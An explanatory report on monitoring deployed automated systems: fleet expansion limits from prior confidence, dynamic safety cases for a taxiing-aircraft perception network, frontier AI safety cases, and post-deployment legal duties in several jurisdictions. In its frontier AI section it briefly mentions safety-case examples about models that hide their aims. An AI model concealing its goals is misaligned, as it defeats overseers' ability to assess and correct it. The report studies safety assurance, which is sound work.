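For long horizons, most of the confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who is 92% sure that the system has no dangerous fault is at least 92% sure that its design will never cause an accident. Accident-free operation raises this lower bound to 95%, but only for a limited period of further operation. No operation precedes the pilot phase, so the bound starts at 92%. An operator who wants 95% from the first day needs an extra safeguard during the pilot, such as a person ready to stop the vehicle.

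### What a growing fleet does to the horizon

The horizon is an amount of operation, which a larger fleet uses up faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time since production began. Total operation can reach $k+1$ times its present amount before the horizon ends, so the elapsed time can grow by a factor of $\sqrt{k+1}$. The further time available is therefore

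$$t_{\text{further}}=\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t_{\text{past}}.$$

With $k=5$, this is 1.45 times the elapsed time. A year of accident-free production supports about 17 more months, whereas a year with a fleet of constant size would support five more years. The production rate makes no difference as long as it stays constant. If the manufacturer quadruples the rate after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5, then returns to 7.2 by year eight.

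### An expansion plan

Bishop and colleagues give the example of vehicles that do a simple job in a controlled place, such as heavy trucks in an open-cast mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months, then the manufacturer adds ten a month. The assessor has 92% prior confidence and wants 95% confidence that no accident will occur.

1. The pilot produces 5 × 24, or 120, vehicle-months without an accident. The horizon is five times that, or 600 vehicle-months.
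2. Five vehicles would take ten years to use this up. With ten more arriving each month, operation over the next $s$ months is $5s+5s^2$ vehicle-months, which reaches 600 after about 10.5 months.
3. Suppose the operator reviews safety once a year. A full year at the planned rate needs 780 vehicle-months, so the operator cannot approve it at 95% confidence.
4. Adding 7.5 vehicles a month instead would use exactly 600 vehicle-months in the year. Bishop and colleagues suggest another solution, adding three a month for the first year and ten a month afterwards, which keeps the horizon above 15 months throughout.
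5. If the year at 7.5 a month passes without an accident, the total is 720 vehicle-months and the new horizon is 3,600. The fleet now has 95 vehicles, and the operator can add up to 34 a month for another year.

The permitted growth rate more than quadruples in a year, so the limit soon matters less than the factory's capacity. The original 92% belief limits the probability of an accident over the fleet's whole life to 8%, so using the whole allowance every year does not add a fresh 5% risk each time. But an error in the 92% carries through every later step of the plan, so a good review includes rechecking where that figure came from.

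### When the method does not apply

Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for the whole life of simple vehicles in controlled environments. They do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a self-driving car for public roads has no dangerous fault. Traffic is too complex for a simple safety monitor to detect every danger, and the car also has to reach its destination in a reasonable time.

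They offer only a short-term approximation for such cars. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the test fleet will have none. For these values, the table gives a horizon of three times past operation. If one car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, the fleet accumulates 13 vehicle-months. The nine cars can then continue for another 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months each.

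This works because the test fleet drives so little. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, 100 vehicle-months add only about a 1% chance of an accident if the assumed accident rate is correct. A commercial fleet of 1,000 cars would drive 10 million kilometres in one month, with a 10% chance of an accident at that rate. That uses up the whole allowance and leaves no room for the possibility that the assumed rate is too low.

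Several other conditions rule the method out or limit it:

- **An accident has occurred.** The belief that the system has no dangerous fault is then false, and confidence drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe system should have no accidents, but any large fleet of road vehicles will eventually have one.
- **The system or its surroundings have changed.** The operator then needs a separate argument that the change did no harm before counting the old record.
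- **The pilot was too narrow.** One test vehicle cannot sample every region where a future fleet will drive.
- **The number of accidents matters more than whether there is one.** An insurer that expects some claims needs a different calculation.

Developers usually try to repair a fault after an accident or near miss. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may only make its failure probability fluctuate, so a repair does not justify resuming the expansion plan where it stopped.

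### Rules to fix before the data arrive

A perception network on a runway fails too often to meet the condition of no dangerous faults. The taxiing aircraft's operator needs rules for expanding, holding or stopping that are based on the barriers and the estimated risk. The operator should write these rules before seeing the data so that nobody can choose a threshold to suit the results.

The next table gives one possible set of rules for taxiing at dusk in wet conditions. The thresholds are illustrative. The risk ratio compares the current estimate with the approved baseline.

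| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 90% range for the risk ratio is below 2 | The operator may add aircraft or airports | Safety board |
| The range extends above 2 | Hold the fleet and its operating conditions as they are | Safety manager |
| The cumulative-sum alarm sounds for failover, or new data conflict with a prior | Restore the original setting and investigate | Safety manager, on the same day |
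| The mean risk ratio exceeds 3 | Pilots steer by hand in this context | Safety board, which informs the regulator |
| An overrun occurs, or the mean risk ratio exceeds 10 | Withdraw the network from all taxiing | Safety board, with the regulator's agreement needed to resume |

If several rows apply, the operator follows the strictest one. With failover relaxed, the 90% range for the path through obscured markings was 0.9 to 2.9, which would rule out any expansion. The data on obscured markings also conflicted with their prior, so the operator would restore the original setting and inspect the runway.

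Denney and Pai say that using their method in practice will require care over who does what, but they do not say who should make which decisions. It makes sense to let one safety manager restrict operation immediately and to require wider agreement before lifting the restriction. The manager responsible for moving aircraft through the airport faster benefits from the relaxed setting, so that person should not decide whether it stays.

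### A worse barrier and no accident

When the operator relaxed emergency braking as well, the estimated risk rose to about 15 times the baseline. Denney and Pai note that this breaches the target even if nobody has seen any harm. The rules above call for withdrawing the network. An operations manager might object that the aircraft has taxied for six months without leaving the runway.

Six months without an overrun is only weak evidence that the risk is as low as approved. With ten taxi operations a day in this context, the higher risk would cause an overrun about once every 14 months. The chance of having none in six months would then be 65%, compared with 97% at the approved risk. The clean record therefore favours the approved risk by a factor of only 1.5, while the barrier data indicate a large increase.

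Restoring the barrier is usually the simplest response, but the operator can also compensate elsewhere in the bow-tie diagram. If failover now fails twice as often, repainting the markings so that they are obscured half as often would return the risk on that path to its old level. The operator would need evidence that the repainting worked, and the other path would be unchanged. The operator could also ask the regulator to approve the higher risk in exchange for a stated benefit, so that the risk is at least accepted openly rather than through gradual drift.

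### The costs of false alarms and late action

The cumulative-sum chart for failover allows a rough comparison between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of acting late.

| | Alarm at a score of 10 | Alarm at a score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year with an integrity of 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Average days to detect a fall to 0.50 | 35 | 27 |

A fall in integrity from 0.75 to 0.50 doubles how often failover fails. At ten taxi operations a day, this adds about 0.00015 expected overruns per day, so detecting the fall eight days sooner prevents about 0.0012 overruns. If such a fall happens once a year, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if an overrun is worse than about 700 unnecessary investigations. If it happens once in ten years, an overrun would have to be worse than about 7,000.

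An investigation takes engineers away from other work and slows runway operations while the original setting is back in place. Staff who have seen several false alarms may also respond slowly to a real one. An overrun can injure people and halt the whole programme, in addition to any repair bills. The operator has to put a value on the effects of both an investigation and an overrun, but can at least use the calculation to see which values would change the choice.

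Acting late is much more dangerous when emergency braking degrades. If its integrity falls from about 0.996 to 0.96, the expected number of overruns rises by about 0.002 a day, about 14 times the increase from the failover problem. A statistical alarm can't help much, because the aircraft needs emergency braking only about once every 17 days. Emergency braking is also the last barrier before the edge of the runway, so its first recorded failure would be an overrun.

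The trigger for the last barrier has to come earlier. The operator can measure how much runway width remains after each emergency stop, test the brakes on a schedule, and treat any proposal to relax the setting as a change that needs approval. If the stops end steadily closer to the edge, that would justify an investigation even if every stop succeeded.

### Changing the safety case

Whatever the operator decides, the safety case must describe the system now in use. If failover stays relaxed, the evidence no longer supports the claim that its integrity is 0.75. The analyst replaces that claim and its evidence, then reviews every claim that depended on it, up to the claim that overruns are acceptably rare. If the operator restores the old setting, the numbers may return to their earlier values, but the safety case should still record the episode and the new monitoring rule.

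The approved baseline should stay in the record after a revision. Suppose an operator raises the risk by a factor of 1.49, updates the safety case and adopts the new level as the baseline, which returns the risk ratio to 1. After three such revisions, the risk is 3.3 times the original, although no comparison exceeded 1.5.

Denney, Habli and Pai proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015. Denney and Pai recall that this proposal first suggested connecting the results of safety monitoring to actions that modify the safety argument. Their newer framework also connects those results to the bow-tie diagram, so that an analyst can see how much the risk has changed as well as which claim has failed. The argument works backwards from each harmful consequence, which is acceptable if its causes are under control. That depends on the barriers being effective and the initiating events having their stated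 probabilities. Each of those claims gets a safety indicator.

AdvoCATE, Denney and Pai's software for building safety cases, implements part of this process. The preliminary version imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates indicators over many missions and links them to the relevant events, barriers and claims. A table marks each indicator green or red, and a dashboard ranks hazards by risk and barriers by integrity. The software also revises the risk estimate.

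People still make most of these decisions. Denney and Pai say a complete framework should show how risk has changed, determine which safeguards an operator could relax without harm, and identify the changes needed to the system and its safety case. Their paper concentrates on the risk calculation and leaves the other two requirements for future work. They expect to automate some changes and generate tasks for people to handle the rest. Their current check that the argument and indicators match does not cover changes to the diagram itself, such as replacing a barrier.

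Other proposals are at a similar stage. In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) derive indicators by looking for reasons why each claim in a safety case might be false. They demonstrate the method on a system that helps automated vehicles through construction zones. For driving more generally, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment during use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The EU-funded CERTAIN project is developing a monitoring and reporting system to make it operational.

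#### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that proposed safety cases for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Many of the proposals mention monitoring after release but give little detail about how its results would change the argument. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, applies the safety case to a specific "deployment window".

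Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. A developer who finds evidence of a dangerous ability could then change the training data or method, as well as add a safeguard at release. The authors warn that a case written only to justify a decision can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a conclusion without scrutiny. Their examples cover models that hide their aims and models that could help make weapons of mass destruction. These illustrate the method but do not include an update to a deployed system.

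Unless a deployment-focused case states which later findings would reopen it, the decision to release the model becomes permanent by default. This is true even if, as a defender of such cases could argue, developers can most easily say no at release and a narrow argument is easier to check. Developers could borrow the rules for the taxiing aircraft by writing down, before release, what rate of misbehaviour would lead them to investigate, restrict access or withdraw the model.

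### Legal duties after deployment

Regulators increasingly require companies to monitor automated systems in use and report what they find. None of the duties below explicitly requires companies to recalculate the original risk estimate, although the EU's rules for driverless vehicles come close.

#### European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its original text, which the European Commission has since amended, requires manufacturers to report without delay any crash that causes serious damage, an airbag deployment or an injury needing medical assistance. It gives them a month to report certain other problems, such as operation outside the operational design domain.

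The manufacturer must also send a yearly report to the authority that approved the vehicle. The report must demonstrate "no inconsistencies" with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on the market. The figures are rates per hour or kilometre, so they include the exposure needed for a comparison.

The reporting rules do not specify how large a difference counts as an inconsistency, or how much operating data the comparison requires. A manufacturer with a small fleet could therefore find no inconsistency because it has too little data. A stronger report would include the largest deterioration that the data cannot rule out, as in a non-inferiority test.

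The EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to use them in managing its risks. Providers must therefore reconsider the risks, but the Act does not require them to update a particular number. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own legislation.

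#### United Nations

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, those countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

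Both versions build on a safety case and in-service monitoring. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global version, says manufacturers would have to investigate and report safety-relevant events and use the lessons to refine their list of hazards. The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, so there may be no approved figure to recalculate unless the manufacturer put one in its safety case.

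Officials are still writing the guidance. A proposal from the European Commission and its research centre, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have manufacturers analyse every reported occurrence but not necessarily make a correction each time. To decide, they would weigh the consequences of the problem against the effects of a change. This is sensible, since a hasty software update can do harm, but it leaves the manufacturer to decide when a series of minor occurrences means a safety barrier has weakened.

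#### United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, including whether it is consistent with a statement of safety principles (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*). This assessment covers the fleet in general, so a good average could hide one manufacturer's declining performance. The Act also provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents (UK Parliament, 2024).

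Much of the detail of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is still to be decided. The part on permits for passenger services took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026), but the government was still consulting on the safety principles that summer.

#### United States

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but not the miles those systems drive, so the agency cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

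The US also takes part in the UN treaty behind the global version of the driverless rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member country decides what to adopt through its own process. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence American regulators and manufacturers.

#### The taxiing aircraft

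European aviation rules published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, set a 72-hour limit for certain occurrence reports. This deadline works for sudden, recognisable events. If a failover disengages the network slightly later each month, there may never be such an event to report, so the operator needs its own rules for detecting the trend.
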